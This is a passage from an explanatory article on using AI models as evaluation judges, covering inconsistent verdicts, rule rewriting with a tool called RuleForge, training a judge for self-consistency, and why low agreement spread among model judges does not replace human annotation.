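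Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two. Clearer rules helped more reliably, at least for one judge. The researchers used a program called RuleForge, in which one AI agent looks for conversations that the rules leave ambiguous and another rewrites the rules to remove the ambiguity. They ran it ten times, took the two rewrites with the best training scores, and tested them on 500 new conversations. With the two rewrites, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all 500 conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent on about 4%.

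Both rewrites added exemptions and stated which rules take priority over others. This may help because the judge can follow written trade-offs instead of making its own unstated ones. The exemptions may also help by leaving fewer violations to find, which would make the verdicts more consistent even if the judge understood the remaining rules no better.

Training the judge also reduced inconsistency. The rate for Google's Gemma 4 fell from 70.9% to 37.5% after the researchers rewarded it for matching its own single-rule verdicts. Because both remedies helped, the researchers attribute the inconsistency to the judges as well as the rules. But a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Training may help a judge cope with poor rules, and a poor judge may do better when the rules are simple. RuleForge also used Gemma for every role (rewriter, searcher and judge), so the new rules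 may suit Gemma better than other readers.

### Why a low spread can mislead

In *Advancing Academic Chatbots*, Favero, Salute and Hardt (2025) had eleven people and two models, Claude and DeepSeek, score AI answers to questions about academic papers on a scale from 1 to 5. For one of the four systems that produced the answers, the average standard deviation was 0.72 among the people and 0.23 between the models. The researchers attribute the models' low spread to their uniform way of scoring.

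Part of the gap comes from the size of the panels. With normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of two scores is on average about 20% below the true value, compared with 2.5% for eleven scores. Correcting for this gives 0.29 for the models and 0.74 for the people if the researchers divided by $k-1$, or 0.41 and 0.77 if they divided by $k$. The models still agreed more closely than the people, but two judges are too few to represent models in general.

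The models also rated this system higher than the people did. Favero and colleagues suggest that the model judges favor long answers with structured detail, which would make them agree with each other for a reason the human readers didn't share. In the six-answer example, two model judges that both scored "quality" as clarity might each give answer 3 a 5 and answer 2 a 2. The standard deviation would be zero on both answers, even if the rubric's writer had meant accuracy.

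Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on 74 real support conversations between people. The average scores of four model judges correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.85. One judge's scores correlated at only 0.40 with the supporters' ratings of their own replies' relevance, and at 0.17 with the empathy ratings from the people they supported. Those ratings were mostly high, which lowers any correlation, and participants don't rate a conversation the way outside annotators would. Still, the judges' agreement didn't guarantee that they had measured empathy as the people in the conversation experienced it.

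### What needs human scores

Model judges can produce a list of suspected faults in a rubric before a team pays any annotators. The team can easily confirm some of these faults by reading the rubric, such as a scale that doesn't state which end is good or two rules that require opposite things. For these faults, it doesn't matter whether the models were reliable.

It is less certain that models and people disagree about the same answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests some overlap. A team could test this on its own material by having about 20 annotators and several model judges score the same 100 answers. It would compare the two spreads among answers with similar averages, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, and that alone could make the spreads rise and fall together. The sample should include answers on which the models agreed,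 because otherwise the team can't find the ones that only people disagreed about.

Even a good match between models and people wouldn't show how widely people will disagree. Models don't get tired. Different models may also have learned from much of the same text, so five models may offer fewer independent readings than five people. If the rubric covers how helpful an answer is, only the answer's intended readers can show whether they want different things from it. New wording also has to be tested on people. RuleForge's rules made Gemma more consistent, but to learn whether they would help annotators agree, a team would have to randomly assign people to the old or new rules.
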